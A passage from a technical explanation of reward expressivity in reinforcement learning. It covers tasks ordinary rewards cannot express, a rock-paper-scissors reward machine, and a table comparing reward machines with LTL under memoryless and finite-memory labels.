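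A third task, "always move in the same direction" on a grid, combines the two problems. Abel and colleagues accept four policies, one for each direction. A reward that depends on the previous direction as well as the current one can penalise every turn. But an agent that always goes right never leaves its row, so a policy that goes right in that row and up everywhere else produces the same run and gets the same reward. Such a reward is therefore enough if the task is to produce a run without turns, but not if the task is to follow one of the four policies.

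Inexpressible tasks also occur outside such constructed cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these settings, ordinary rewards could not express some of the sets. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies in a set became less alike.

Skalse and Abate add the task of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which requires randomness. No ordinary reward makes this the only optimal policy. In repeated play, however, a machine that stores the last two throws can give a reward of 1 whenever the last three throws are all different. If a policy ignores the past and uses the three throws with probabilities r, p and s, the probability of this reward is 6rps, which reaches its maximum of 2/9 only when r, p and s are equal. A player with memory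 could do better by repeating rock, paper, scissors in order, so this reward encourages randomness only in players without memory. For a single throw, the expected reward is again a weighted average, so only a label that depends on the policy would help.

### Are reward machines weaker than LTL?

Answers to this question seem to contradict each other. One argument, mentioned earlier, places reward machines below LTL because they cannot specify infinite sequences. Li and colleagues, in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, note that reward machines subsume both LTL over finite traces and regular expressions. Subramani and colleagues find reward machines and LTL incomparable. The answers concern different comparisons, and two of these also depend on the labels:

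| Comparison | Memoryless labels | Labels with finite memory |
|---|---|---|
| sets of finite runs | reward machines express more | equal |
| sets of infinite runs, if the machine accepts by reaching a terminal state | incomparable | LTL expresses more |
| orderings of policies by discounted reward or probability | incomparable | incomparable |

On finite runs, reward machines with accepting states can express every regular requirement, while LTLf can express only the star-free ones unless its labels encode counts.

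On infinite runs, a reward machine that signals success by reaching a terminal state can accept a run only after some finite history guarantees success, so it cannot express "the robot is in the office infinitely often". But with memoryless labels, reward machines are still not strictly less expressive than LTL, because a machine can require that the robot's first coffee visit come at an even step, which LTL cannot. In the corridor, the robot can go to the office, bump into the wall n times and then fetch coffee, which it reaches at step n + 5. Any given LTL formula over the transitions fails to distinguish n bumps from n + 1 once n is large enough, although only one of those two runs meets the requirement.

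Labels with finite memory remove this advantage, since one of them can mean "the current step is even". With such labels, LTL can express every omega-regular requirement, including everything these machines can, but the machines still cannot express "infinitely often". On infinite runs, these machines are therefore weaker than LTL if labels have finite memory, but not if labels are memoryless.

For orderings, neither kind of label changes the answer, because the results about jumps and about three policies hold for both.
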